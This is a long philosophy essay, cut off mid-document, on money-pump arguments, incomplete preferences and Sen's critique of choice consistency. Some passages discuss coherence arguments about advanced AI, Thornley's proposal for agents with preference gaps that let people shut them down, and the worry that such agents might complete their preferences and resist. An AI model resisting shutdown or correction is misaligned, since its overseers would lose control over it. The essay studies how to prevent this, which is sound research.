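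Finally, the prediction is useful only if we can infer something about what a machine will do from the fact that it maximises expected utility. Bales argues that we can infer nothing from that fact alone. An agent who pays a penny each time to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple could still be maximising expected utility, if it values bananas most at first, then carrots, then apples. To predict its behaviour, we need to know what it values, and we cannot learn that from the money-pump argument.

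Bales does accept the weaker claim that the work of making systems competent will probably push them towards approximately maximising expected utility, especially in situations they often meet or where others are likely to exploit them. This is plausible, but it concerns which habits work well in a particular environment. Rhoda could agree with it and still see no reason to change her attitude to risk.

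### Rules, prices and rankings

A money pump depends on how preferences fit together, not on what they are about. Someone who refuses to sell her vote can rank every outcome in which she keeps it above every outcome in which she sells it, and prefer more money to less within each group. Each trade she accepts moves her up this ranking, so no series of trades can leave her where she started but with less money. If she turns down a fortune for her vote, she will be poorer than if she had sold it, but she will not be worse off by her own preferences.

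She might extend her rule to risks, and pay a penny for any reduction, however tiny, in the chance that someone will sell her vote without her consent. This violates continuity, and many people would find it excessive. But each penny gets her a lower risk, which is worth having by her standards. Bales calls such an agent "quasi-exploited" rather than exploited, because she faces no guaranteed loss.

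People who refuse to make trade-offs are more likely to lose by their own standards. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes an experiment from 2000 in which researchers asked people about Robert, a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. Most were angry with Robert for even considering the question. Suppose he wants only to save as many lives as possible, and he buys the transplant, which saves one life, but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three. If he had bought the machine instead, he would have saved two more people and spent $900,000 less. To avoid such results, he has to act as if he put a consistent price on a life, at least when the options are small compared with his budget, even if he never thinks of a figure.

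If Robert's principle is that a hospital must not abandon a child already in its care, the comparison does not show that he has failed by his own standards. He has knowingly accepted saving fewer lives to keep to that principle. The argument counts against him only if he claims to care about nothing but the number of lives saved, or if he applies his principle in a way that saves fewer of the children it is meant to protect.

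Someone who cannot rank the army against the priesthood might exchange a well-paid army post for the priesthood, and later exchange the priesthood for an army post with lower pay. She would not have chosen, at either step, something she liked less than what she had.

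## Must a rational agent be able to rank every pair of options?

The woman who moves from the army to the priesthood and back again for lower pay loses money without ever choosing something she likes less than what she has. She prefers higher army pay to lower, and her preferences contain no cycle, but they violate the completeness axiom because she does not rank the priesthood against either army post. Defenders of the axiom blame her loss on this incompleteness, while others think her mistake was accepting the second offer.

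### Why Nora is not indifferent

Suppose the army offers Nora $40,000 a year and she cannot rank this against the priesthood. The army then raises its offer by $1. If she had been indifferent, the extra dollar would have made her prefer the army, just as it would make her prefer the better paid of two otherwise identical army posts. But she is as torn as before. Philosophers say that she has a preferential gap between the two careers, which they recognise because it persists when either option improves slightly. It need not persist after a large improvement, and a salary of $400,000 might well lead her to prefer the army.

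*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* discusses an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang that makes it less plausible that the person comparing the two lives just knows too little about them. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant jasmine would taste better than the first tea but still not better than the coffee. Nobody is better placed than she is to say which drink she likes more. Some philosophers nevertheless hold that one drink must be better, or the two equally good, and that she cannot tell which. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* uses a choice between law and playing the clarinet to discuss another view, that it may be indeterminate what a person's ranking is.

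The economist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory, as quoted in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026). His 1962 article gives an example, retold in *Money-Pump Arguments*, of someone who prefers a cup of cocoa to a gamble between coffee and tea if coffee is the likely result, but prefers the gamble if coffee is unlikely. If her preferences were complete and continuous, there would have to be an exact probability of coffee, perhaps 43.7%, at which she was indifferent. It is easier to believe that, for a range of probabilities, she cannot say which option she prefers.

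According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), Savage saw how hard it is to tell indifference from incompleteness and chose to work with the relation "is not preferred to". Of any two options, at least one is not preferred to the other, so this relation is complete. But as in Hammond's argument, requiring this relation to be transitive would rule out Nora's preference for the army at $40,001 over the army at $40,000.

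van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, conclude that examples like the extra dollar need not reveal any problem for rational choice, and that they arguably do so only if the underlying ranking is complete. This fits Nora's case. If she has a gap, she prefers nothing on offer to the priesthood and nothing to the army at $40,001, so she can reasonably take either. She runs into difficulty only if we insist on counting her as indifferent.

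In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson answers the complaint that completeness asks too much of a limited mind. On his view, a preference is a disposition to arrive at a ranking if one compares two options. Similarly, a calculator can add any two numbers it is given without storing every sum in advance. This answers the complaint for people who have never thought about a particular pair of options, but Nora has compared the two careers at length without arriving at a ranking.

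### Several utility functions at once

A set of utility functions can represent Nora's preferences, even though no single function can. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) credits Truman Bewley, Teddy Seidenfeld and others with working out this approach. An agent prefers one option to another exactly when every utility function in the set gives it the higher expected utility. Where the functions disagree, she has a gap. The set may be infinite, but Nora's could contain just two functions, one giving more weight to adventure and the other to service.

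| Option | Utility, with more weight on adventure | Utility, with more weight on service |
|---|---|---|
| Army at $40,000 | 10 | 4 |
| Army at $40,001 | 10.01 | 4.01 |
| Priesthood | 6 | 8 |
| Teaching | 7 | 5 |
| Coin toss between the army at $40,000 and the priesthood | 8 | 6 |

Both functions give the better-paid army post a higher utility than the other army post, so she prefers it. The two functions rank the army and the priesthood differently, and a dollar is far too little to change that. Her preferences still obey transitivity and independence, because preferences based on the expected utility of a single function always do, and so do the preferences that all the functions share.

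The table also shows that Nora prefers a coin toss between the army and the priesthood to teaching, since 8 is more than 7 and 6 is more than 5, even though she cannot rank teaching against either career. Someone with complete preferences would prefer such a gamble to teaching only if she preferred at least one of its prizes to teaching. Anyone who finds Nora's preference unacceptable has a reason to doubt either that gaps in preferences are rational or that this is the right way to represent them.

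We still need a rule for choosing. The most permissive rule allows Nora to take any option unless she prefers another available one, so she may become a teacher if there is no coin to toss. Isaac Levi's rule, which allowed a person with unsettled values to make the Allais choices, is stricter and allows only options that are best according to at least one utility function in the set. Teaching is not best according to either of Nora's functions or any weighted average of them, so Levi's rule does not allow her to choose it.

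*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports signs of both incomplete and intransitive preferences in the same data. A set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences but not intransitive ones, so it may not fully describe people's actual choices.

Gaps also create a puzzle about risk. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of two envelopes gets the army contract and which gets the priesthood contract, and then adds $1 to the left envelope. If the army contract is on the left, Nora compares the army plus a dollar with the priesthood, and she has no preference. If it is on the right, she compares the priesthood plus a dollar with the army, and again she has no preference. So she knows that however the coin landed, she would not prefer the contents of the left envelope. But the left envelope gives her the same even chance of the two careers as the right one, plus a dollar.

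In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson argue that Nora must prefer the left envelope, because it gives her the same chances as the right one, but of outcomes she prefers. The opposing principle allows her to have no preference, because she is certain not to like what is in the right envelope less than what is in the left. Nora's two utility functions support Francis and Gustafsson, since both rank the left envelope higher. If a dollar adds 0.01 to the utility of either career, the left envelope has an expected utility of 8.01 on the first function and 6.01 on the second, compared with 8 and 6 for the right.

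### A loss she can refuse

Suppose Nora holds the army post at $40,000 and knows in advance about two offers from a recruiter. She can first exchange the army for the priesthood. If she does, she can then exchange the priesthood for the army at $39,999. If she makes both exchanges, she loses a dollar.

Nora can refuse either of her offers, whereas the professor with cyclic preferences accepted the dean's because he preferred each new post to the one he held. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson calls a pump like Nora's non-forcing and admits that it is a poor way to exploit anyone, since the recruiter may only get her to swap one post for another.

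The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed that Nora can protect herself by never taking an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. She turned down the army at $40,000 when she moved to the priesthood, so she would refuse the army at $39,999.

This rule never makes her act against her preferences, provided that these are transitive, that she knows which offers are coming and that she can predict her later choices. Suppose she turned down X to reach a choice between Y and Z. She would not have done this if she preferred X to both. Now suppose she prefers X to Y, so the rule makes her take Z. She cannot prefer Y to Z, because then, by transitivity, she would also prefer X to Z and would not have turned X down.

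The rule follows from a broader one that Thornley calls the Caprice Rule, after a similar rule for people with several probability functions. The Caprice Rule also prevents missed gains. Suppose that after moving to the priesthood, Nora could exchange it for an army post paying $40,001. If she refuses to leave the army, she keeps her $40,000 post when she could have had one paying a dollar more. Under the Caprice Rule, she moves to the priesthood and may then stay there or take the better-paid army post.

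This is much easier than the resolute choice that would have saved Rhoda. Nora never prefers to depart from her plan, so she needs only the mild form of resoluteness that Gustafsson calls conservative.

Petersen proves more general results in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He calls an agent invulnerable if her preferences never force her to accept a sure loss and, when they leave her free to choose, she never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Her preferences may be incomplete, but they must not contain a cycle in which she likes each option at least as much as the next and strictly prefers at least one option to the next. Without uncertainty, avoiding such cycles is enough to protect her from forced losses, even if she considers every offer in isolation.

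To avoid the unforced losses as well, she needs a rule for choosing between plans. Under Petersen's rule, she considers the plans she finds acceptable at each point and picks one that was not already worse than another such plan at an earlier point. He proves that this is enough for someone who follows whichever plan looks best, including under uncertainty, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what she plans to do after it. If she also predicts her later choices by backward induction, the rule is enough even when the probability does depend on her plans. Being unable to rank some options therefore does not by itself expose anyone to foreseeable losses.

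### Are there coherence theorems?

Thornley mainly criticises an argument about advanced AI, of the kind Yudkowsky made. Its first premise is that certain "coherence theorems" show that an agent who does not maximise expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if it is worse than another available one in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley checked the theorems people cite and concluded that none of them shows this.

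| Theorem | What it establishes | Why Thornley thinks it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's, Savage's, and Bolker and Jeffrey's | An agent who obeys certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility | None of them mentions dominated strategies |
| Dutch book theorems | Someone whose beliefs break the laws of probability will accept bets that together lose money | They restrict beliefs and leave preferences free |
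| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It concerns neither preferences nor losses |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The complete class theorem comes closest to supporting the argument, but it does not apply to Nora because it assumes completeness, the axiom she violates. Thornley adds that money pumps cannot make up for this. They depend on assumptions about how agents choose, and Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness.

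One critic replied that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem is too narrow, because every theorem has conditions and a summary in ordinary English need not list them all. The critic also supplied a small theorem, which assumes that an agent has a price, positive or negative, for moving from any possible world to any other, and that no series of moves returning it to its starting point costs it money. If such an agent would pay to move from one world to a second, and from the second to a third, it would demand money to move from the third back to the first.

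This is a theorem about coherence, but it assumes completeness, as the critic acknowledged, because the agent has a price for every move. It concludes only that preferences should not run in a circle. By the end of the exchange, Thornley and the critic agreed about the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake. Thornley is right on the point that matters for Nora, because a theorem that assumes she already ranks the two careers cannot show that she must.

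### Gustafsson's case for completeness

Gustafsson accepts that the recruiter's two offers don't force Nora to lose anything. In *Money-Pump Arguments* he constructs a longer series of offers that is meant to force a loss. Nora again begins with the army post at $40,000, and the trading ends as soon as she accepts an offer.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Gustafsson's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
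| 1. Pay $1 to stay in the army | Army at $39,999 | She gets offer 2 | She must accept |
| 2. Pay $2 to stay in the army | Army at $39,998 | She gets offer 3 | She may do either |
| 3. Exchange the army for the priesthood | Priesthood | She gets offer 4 | She must accept |
| 4. Exchange the army for the priesthood with $1 less | Priesthood with $1 less | Army at $40,000 | She may do either |

The verdicts depend on a principle of precaution. Nora should not move on to a later choice if it might leave her with something worse than she can have now and cannot get her anything better. If she refuses the third offer, she might end up with the priesthood and a dollar less, which is worse than the priesthood, or with the army, which is not better. So she must accept it. At the second offer she is therefore choosing between the army at $39,998 and the priesthood, and might choose either. This means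 that if she refuses the first offer, she might end up with $39,998 instead of $39,999, and could not get anything she prefers. So she accepts, and pays a dollar for a post she could have kept for nothing by refusing every offer.

Nora can reply that she doesn't need precautions. Under Thornley's rule, she won't take a worse-paid priesthood after turning down the ordinary one, or the army at $39,998 after turning it down at $39,999. She can refuse all four offers and keep her $40,000 without ever passing up anything she prefers.

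Gustafsson defends the principle by returning to the case with two offers. Someone who makes both exchanges ends up with less than she could have kept, so her sequence of choices is irrational. Some single choice in it must then be irrational too, assuming that her preferences are not. It cannot be the second, because by then the army at $40,000 is no longer available and she has no preference between the remaining options, so it must be the first. Whether the first choice is rational cannot depend on what she will do later. Leaving the army was therefore irrational even if she then refuses the second offer.

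This conclusion is hard to accept. Suppose Nora is about to leave the army for the priesthood and is certain that she will stay there. Before she goes, the army announces that anyone who leaves may return for a dollar less. On Gustafsson's principle, the announcement makes it irrational for her to leave, although it only adds an offer that she knows she will refuse. He grants that this may seem puzzling when someone is certain of her later choice, but replies that the argument made no assumptions about what she believes. That is true, but it may be a reason to distrust the argument, since what she expects to do later surely bears on what she should do now.

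### Should it matter what she turned down?

The dispute is ultimately about Gustafsson's claim that the second choice cannot be the irrational one. He regards an option Nora has already turned down as a sunk cost, which should not influence what she does next.

*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* supports him with a pair of cases. In the first, Nora turned down the army at $40,001 for the priesthood, and may now exchange the priesthood for the army at $40,000. In the second, she turned down the priesthood with an extra dollar for the army at $40,000, and may now exchange the army for the ordinary priesthood. To avoid a sure loss, she must keep the priesthood in the first case and the army in the second. But she has the same two options in both cases, so if the rationality of a choice depends only on the available options, nothing can justify treating the cases differently. The paper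 concludes that we should give up the idea that it is less rational to make a series of choices that one knows will end badly. Someone with incomparable options can then lose money through such a series without being any less rational.

If that is correct, falling for the pump is not a fault, so the pump is no argument for completeness. But one can also doubt that Nora would be honouring a sunk cost. The usual example of that mistake is a man who sits through a dull film because he has paid for the ticket, although he would rather leave and the money is gone whatever he does. Nora, by contrast, never gives up anything she would rather have. She cannot rank her two options, so she has to choose between them in some other way, such as tossing a coin or picking the first in alphabetical order. Remembering what she turned down works just as well, and it saves her a dollar.

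The rule has drawbacks. Nora breaks Hammond's consistency condition by following it, because she might take either option if first faced with the priesthood and the army at $39,999, but will take only the priesthood after leaving the better-paid army post. She also has to remember what she has turned down and decide how far back to look. If she turned down $40,000 at twenty, must she refuse $39,999 at forty? It seems more sensible to apply the rule only where she could foresee the later offer, since otherwise ending up with less than she might once have had is bad luck.

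### Would she gain by making up her mind?

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who write about AI, argue that agents like Nora have a motive to complete their preferences even if nobody can force them to lose. In their example, the two of them share a mushroom pizza and will swap it only if neither objects. Both would prefer pepperoni, but they disagree about where anchovy ranks. When someone offers to swap the mushroom for anchovy, one of them refuses, so they miss the chance to then swap anchovy for pepperoni. They would do better to agree in advance to make both swaps. But that agreement amounts to ranking anchovy between the other two, and a pair who made enough such agreements would end up with a complete ranking.

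Thornley replies that the pair lose only because they consider each swap in isolation. If they knew that pepperoni was coming, they would accept the anchovy under the Caprice Rule without ranking it. If they did not know, they would never discover they had missed anything, and so would feel no pressure to change.

Someone who designs an agent could still complete its preferences in advance, but this helps less than one might expect. Suppose an agent can't see ahead and chooses A over B with probability p. In one possible situation, choosing B would later bring the chance of an improved A, so the agent misses out by choosing A. In another, choosing A would later bring the chance of an improved B, so it misses out by choosing B. If the situations are equally likely, the probability of missing out is

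0.5 × p + 0.5 × (1 − p) = 0.5

whatever p is, and a fixed preference between A and B makes no difference. If the first situation has a probability of 0.6, a designer can bring the figure down to 0.4 by making the agent always choose B. To bring it lower, the designer has to give the agent foresight, and an agent with foresight can use the Caprice Rule.

Wentworth objects that an agent that thinks ahead may still not know which trades it will get. Thornley replies that the agent can treat an uncertain later trade as a gamble and compare it with its other options. Wentworth also points out that in all of Thornley's examples the agent would be just as content with completed preferences. Thornley concedes this. If Nora came to prefer the army, she would choose it, and she has nothing against that now. Her preferences therefore give her no reason to resist or to seek a change that would make them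 complete.

This matters to Thornley because he hopes to design artificial agents that let people shut them down, and his proposal requires that the agents lack certain preferences. The proposal might fail if they gradually completed their preferences. Several critics suspected that the Caprice Rule itself would cause this, since every choice an agent makes restricts its later ones.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen answers with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off towards the water. Its walk shows which plan it picked, not that it preferred that plan. Petersen also considers cases without chance events in which agents face choices they had never thought of. If no new options turn up, the agents'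 preferences do not become any more complete. If some do, there is a permanent limit on how much more complete those preferences can become.

### Making her choose anyway

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study what happens when someone like Nora has to state a preference. They suppose that each time she must choose, she combines her two utility functions using a weight w for the first and 1 − w for the second, and that w varies a little from one occasion to the next. With the utilities given earlier, she chooses the army over the priesthood if

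10w + 4(1 − w) > 6w + 8(1 − w)

which holds when w is more than 0.5. Suppose w averages 0.6 and varies with a standard deviation of 0.1. She will then choose the army about 84% of the time and the priesthood about 16%. Between the two army salaries she will always choose the higher, because her functions agree.

An observer who assumes that she has a single utility function will think the 16% are mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a fully rational person who makes forced choices in this way appears to have limited rationality, and seems most erratic where her two utility functions conflict most.

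One analysis concerns a robot that learns what a person wants and may act for her, do nothing or leave the decision to her. If the robot is certain that it knows her utilities and believes she makes mistakes, it never does best by leaving the decision to her. If she may answer that two options are incomparable, and the robot represents her with several utility functions, leaving the decision to her is never worse than the other choices, provided she is rational. Developers who train language models on human preferences generally make people pick one of two answers, so the data cannot distinguish someone who was torn between the answers from someone who chose carelessly.

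The proof assumes that a person with two utility functions can be fully rational, so it cannot persuade anyone who denies this. But it weakens the old defence of completeness, which is that people choose in the end. Nora's forced choices don't reveal a ranking, and if we treat them as though they did, we will conclude that she is confused.

Psychologists have long regarded it as irrational to choose differently just because the same options are worded differently. Sher and McKenzie (2022), in *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects*, point out that this standard assumes complete preferences. If Nora cannot rank the two careers, a recruiter's wording may affect which one she chooses without making her contradict any preference she has.

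It is correspondingly hard for an observer to establish that someone's preferences are orderly but incomplete. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Ribeiro and Daniel Cajueiro, 2025) finds that when researchers cannot decide which menus people choose from, dropping completeness makes it computationally hard to check whether the observed choices fit any such preferences. An economist may therefore have a good practical reason to assume that people can rank everything, but that reason concerns testing theories and does not make Nora irrational.

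## Are choices that follow social or moral norms inconsistent?

An economist who assumes that Nora can rank all her options will mistake some of her choices for errors. He can also misread the choices of a polite dinner guest, for a different reason. The guest can rank slices of cake, because she prefers larger ones, but whether she takes a particular slice depends on which others are on the plate.

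### The polite guest

In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen used guests like her to criticise the usual tests of rational choice. *What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List 2017) presents the cake case as one governed by a rule of etiquette that nobody may take the largest slice, because that would be greedy.

| Slices on the plate | Slices a guest may take |
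|---|---|
| Large, medium, small | Medium or small |
| Medium, small | Small |

The rule breaks contraction consistency. If C(T) stands for the acceptable options in a menu T, this condition requires that

if x is in C(T), and S is a smaller menu within T that still contains x, then x is in C(S).

Let T be the plate with three slices and S the plate with two. The medium slice is in C(T) but not in C(S).

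Contraction consistency is attractive because removing one option should never make another unacceptable. If no slice on the full plate is better than the medium one, removing a slice cannot leave a better one. No fixed ranking of the slices can produce both lines of the table. If the medium slice is acceptable when all three are there, U(medium) must be at least as great as U(small), but if it is unacceptable when only those two are there, U(medium) must be less than U(small).

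Tyson's satisficer broke the same condition because a long menu kept him from noticing that he preferred one option to another. But the guest can see all three slices, and she would make the same choices however long she thought about them.

### Consistent with what?

From the 1930s, economists following Paul Samuelson tried to state the conditions of rational choice without guessing at what goes on in people's minds. Contraction consistency suits this project because anyone can check it against a list of menus and choices. Sen considers the idea of such a check "essentially confused", arguing that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

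Two choices conflict only relative to what the chooser is trying to do, whereas two statements can contradict each other whatever the speaker wants. If the guest is trying to get as much cake as she can, she fails when she takes the small slice and leaves the medium one, but if she is trying to get as much as she can without being greedy, she succeeds both times. Conversely, a person who wants as much cake as possible but always takes the smallest slice satisfies contraction consistency, even though she defeats her own purpose every time.

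Sen extended the criticism to other axioms, including independence and the sure-thing principle, in *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?* (1995). He accepted that there are practical reasons for using such conditions, but thought that any defence of them must refer to something besides the choices. This point defends the guest better than it defends Rhoda. Nobody would call the guest confused once they know that she cares about manners, but philosophers know that Rhoda cares only about money and still disagree about whether she pursues it rationally.

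Some apparent violations don't require unusual aims. In another of Sen's examples, a distant acquaintance invites someone to tea, and she accepts. If he had offered her a choice of tea or cocaine, she would have stayed at home. Suppose she assigns a utility of 10 to tea with a host who does not use cocaine, 5 to staying at home and 0 to tea with a host who does. Without the offer of cocaine, she thinks there is a 10% chance that he uses it, so tea has an expected utility of 9. The offer makes her certain that he does, and the expected utility of tea falls to 0. She maximises expected utility in both cases, but she breaks contraction consistency, because she chooses to stay at home from the larger menu but not from the smaller one.

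Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, explain how the tea example differs from the case of the fruit or cake at a party. The woman cares about the sort of person she has tea with, and we can describe this without mentioning the menu, which only gives her information about him. The party guest learns nothing from the plate about how good the medium slice is, but she cares whether it is the largest slice there, and we cannot describe that without mentioning the other slices.

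Moral principles can refer to the menu too. Bhattacharyya and colleagues recount a 1957 example from R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in which an arbitrator settles a dispute partly by considering how far each side falls short of the most it could have received. Suppose Ann and Ben could each have got up to 10, and he awards them 5 each. If it then turns out that Ann could never have got more than 5, the same award would give her the most she could have got but leave Ben 5 short. The arbitrator therefore moves the settlement in Ben's favour, although the even split is still available. He too breaks contraction consistency, out of concern for fairness.

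### Who does the choosing

In his 1997 article *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen added that preferences may depend on who makes the choice as well as on the menu. In his example, someone at a garden party spots the most comfortable chair. She would be delighted if the host led her to it, but she will not rush to claim it herself. In the same way, our guest may happily eat the large slice if the host puts it on her plate, because she objects only to helping herself to it.

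A ranking of who ends up with which slice leaves this out. Sen called such end results "culmination outcomes" and contrasted them with "comprehensive outcomes", which also include the process that led to them and the act of choosing. He thought that a person who cares about the process can still be maximising something, but that the standard assumption about which patterns her choices will show has to change.

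The article also deals with people who must choose before they have managed to rank their options. Sen distinguished between two things that such a person might look for:

- a *best* option, which is at least as good as every other option in the menu
- a *maximal* option, to which no other option in the menu is preferred.

Every best option is maximal, but a maximal option need not be best. Sen illustrates this with Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved because it could not decide between two haystacks. If it could not rank them, neither was best, but both were maximal. Starving was worse than either, so it should have eaten one. The permissive rule that let Nora take either career allows any maximal option. If a person's preferences are complete, the best options and the maximal ones are the same.

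The distinction doesn't account for the polite guest's choice, because choosing maximal options always satisfies contraction consistency if the preferences are fixed. If the medium slice is maximal on the full plate, she does not prefer the small slice to it, so it should still be maximal when the large one has gone. To represent her manners, Sen suggested that a person may first limit herself to a "permissible" part of the menu and then choose a maximal option within it.

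### Leaving out what the norm forbids

Bossert and Suzumura (2008) build a theory on a similar idea in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*. They represent a norm as a list of pairs, each consisting of a menu and an option that the norm forbids in that menu. The remaining options are admissible, and every menu must have at least one. A person's choices are rational given the norm if, for some fixed ranking, she chooses from every menu exactly the admissible options that rank at least as high as all the other admissible ones.

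In the cake example, the list includes the large slice from the full plate and the medium slice from the plate of two. Suppose a hungry guest ranks the slices strictly by size.

| Slices on the plate | Admissible slices | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Large, medium, small | Medium, small | Medium |
| Medium, small | Small | Small |

One ranking now yields both choices, and it is the ranking we would expect from someone who likes cake. The theory also fits a guest who has no preference about size, since she may take either of the smaller slices from the full plate. If only one slice is left, the norm forbids taking it, so we must add going without cake to the menu so that she has an admissible option. Sen discusses a similar case, in which a diner leaves the last apple in the basket but would have taken one if there had been two.

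Nick Baigent and Wulf Gaertner had earlier proposed that the guest chooses her second-ranked option whenever she has a single favourite. Bossert and Suzumura object that this gives strange results for other foods. If the basket holds one apple and one orange, and the guest prefers apples, politeness hardly requires her to take the orange, because the other guests may prefer oranges.

Bossert and Suzumura's theory still rules out some behaviour. Suppose the plate holds an enormous slice along with the medium and the small one. The norm forbids the enormous slice and leaves the same two admissible as before. If our hungry guest now takes the small slice, no fixed ranking fits her choices, and the norm does not explain them either. Bossert and Suzumura prove a general version of this test. They count one option as revealed to be at least as good as another if the person chooses it from some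 menu in which the other is admissible. Her choices fit some ranking, given the norm, if and only if she never passes over an admissible option that is revealed to be at least as good as every admissible option in the menu. If the ranking must also be transitive, the test must also cover chains of such comparisons.

The theory assumes, however, that people never break the norm. Bhattacharyya and colleagues imagine a guest who is extraordinarily fond of mangoes and has not eaten one for five years. He may take the last mango from the tray, though he would never take the last pear. They add that it is unnatural to say that any norm forbids Luce and Raiffa's arbitrator to choose the even split, because he has a reason against it that he weighs against other reasons. Bossert and Suzumura's method suits norms that always take priority, but people usually weigh manners against what they want to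 eat.

### Weighing politeness against cake

Dietrich and List allow for this competition. They represent a moral theory by specifying which properties matter in a given context and which sets of properties outweigh which others. To apply the theory, we identify the set of relevant properties that each option has in its context. An option is permissible if its set weighs at least as much as that of every available alternative.

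For the rule of etiquette, the only property that matters is being polite, which we define as not being the largest slice available. On the full plate, the medium and small slices are both polite, so they tie and both outweigh the large slice. On the plate of two, only the small slice is polite. This yields exactly the permissions in the first table.

A guest with an appetite cares about size as well. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, describe a character called Polite Pauline, who puts politeness first and considers size only among options that are equally polite. If we apply her priorities to the cake, she ranks the possible lists of properties in this order:

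{medium, polite} > {small, polite} > {large} > {medium} > {small}

Pauline takes the medium slice from the full plate, where that is polite. She takes the small slice from the plate of two because she ranks {small, polite} above {medium}. A hungrier guest might move {large} up one place, above {small, polite}. He would make the same two choices as Pauline, but if the plate held only the large and small slices, he would take the large one despite looking greedy.

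In this account, Pauline cares about the same properties at every party, but whether the medium slice has one of them depends on which other slices are on offer. Dietrich and List contrast her with Weak-willed William, whose concerns change with his surroundings. He is as polite as Pauline until he smells chocolate, and then he cares only about size. They suggest that many effects of wording and presentation resemble William's case, whereas following a norm usually resembles Pauline's.

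We cannot always tell from someone's choices alone which account is right. Dietrich and List show that if we can explain her choices by supposing that different properties matter to her in different contexts, we can also explain them by supposing that the same properties matter to her in every context. The second explanation may need properties that refer to the context, such as being polite when there is no chocolate around. To decide between the two, we would need other evidence, such as what William says about himself.

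The method also applies to serious moral choices. Dietrich and List discuss an example from Alex Voorhoeve, inspired by Larry Temkin's work, in which someone can cure one young person of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion from a very slight one. Suppose these options would produce total welfare of 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 respectively. She chooses the option with the greater total welfare unless it means letting someone die to spare others a trivial burden, which she thinks is disrespectful. Offered two options at a time, she helps the 10,000 rather than the one, and the billions rather than the 10,000, but the one rather than the billions.

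These choices form a circle, like the preferences of the man with the three university posts. If all three options are available, she helps the 10,000, because helping the billions would be disrespectful to the person who is dying. If no cure for that person exists, helping the billions is not disrespectful, so she helps them. Like the cake guest, she rejects an option in the smaller menu that she accepts in the larger one. But we can represent her with a single transitive ranking that places every list of properties without disrespect above every list with it, and otherwise orders them by total welfare. This ranking applies to the properties that the options have in each context, and no ranking of the three options themselves would fit her choices.

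### Describing the slices more fully

If taking the medium slice is polite with one plate and greedy with the other, the guest may not have the same option both times. Neumann (2007), in *Choosing and Describing*, argues that Sen's cases look inconsistent only because their descriptions leave out features crucial to the choice. Neumann would add a plain fact, such as that the slice is the largest on the plate, rather than the judgement that taking it is rude. The plain fact is enough for the guest to apply her rule.

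Bhattacharyya and colleagues develop a general method for this. They treat an option from two different menus as the same unless the menus differ in some feature that the chooser's norm refers to. The options on the full plate are then the large slice as the largest, and the medium and small slices as not the largest. The options on the plate of two are the medium slice as the largest and the small slice as not the largest. Since "the medium slice as the largest" was not on the full plate, the second menu is no longer part of the first, so contraction consistency does not apply. A fixed ranking now fits both choices if it puts every slice that is not the largest above every slice that is.

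The guest could still break contraction consistency under this description. Suppose she takes the medium slice from a plate that also holds an enormous, a large and a small one. Someone else then takes the large slice, and she switches to the small one. The medium slice was never the largest, so it is still the same option, and her manners give her no reason to switch. If we included the entire menu in the description of every slice, no two menus would share an option, and the condition would rule nothing out. How much redescription the theory can allow without becoming empty is a separate dispute.

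Dietrich and List have reservations about putting such features into the options from the start. An observer does not know in advance which features the guest will notice, and has to infer this from what she does. The same piece of cake is also, in a legitimate sense, on both plates, and describing it as two different options obscures this. Their own method keeps the piece of cake the same and lets its properties vary.

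Bossert and Suzumura say that their theory allows a "peaceful co-existence" between Sen's criticism and the traditional approach. Bhattacharyya and colleagues think that such theories, including their own, don't answer the criticism and even strengthen it. To describe the slices properly, a theorist must already know which manners the guest cares about, and a list of her choices doesn't include this information. If her choices break contraction consistency, either she is incoherent or the description has left out something she cares about, and an outside observer can never completely rule out the second. The observer can therefore say only that she is incoherent if the description covers everything that matters to her. Bhattacharyya and colleagues don't conclude that there must always be some hidden concern that would make sense of her conduct.

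This seems right, and it concedes Sen's main point. A defender of contraction consistency can still require it of people whose concerns we know, but can no longer use it to test choices without knowing those concerns. Neumann accepts something similar, describing the remaining notion of consistency as clearer and more resilient but "less aggressive".

The concession also limits what Hammond's argument can prove about the guest. He derived contraction consistency from the premise that an agent's behaviour should depend only on the consequences available to her. If the consequences are only slices of cake, she rejects this premise, because she also cares about what she leaves for others. If they include whether she took the largest slice, she can accept the premise, but removing the largest slice changes which consequences are available, so she may choose differently without breaking any condition.

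## Can every principled agent be redescribed as a utility maximiser?

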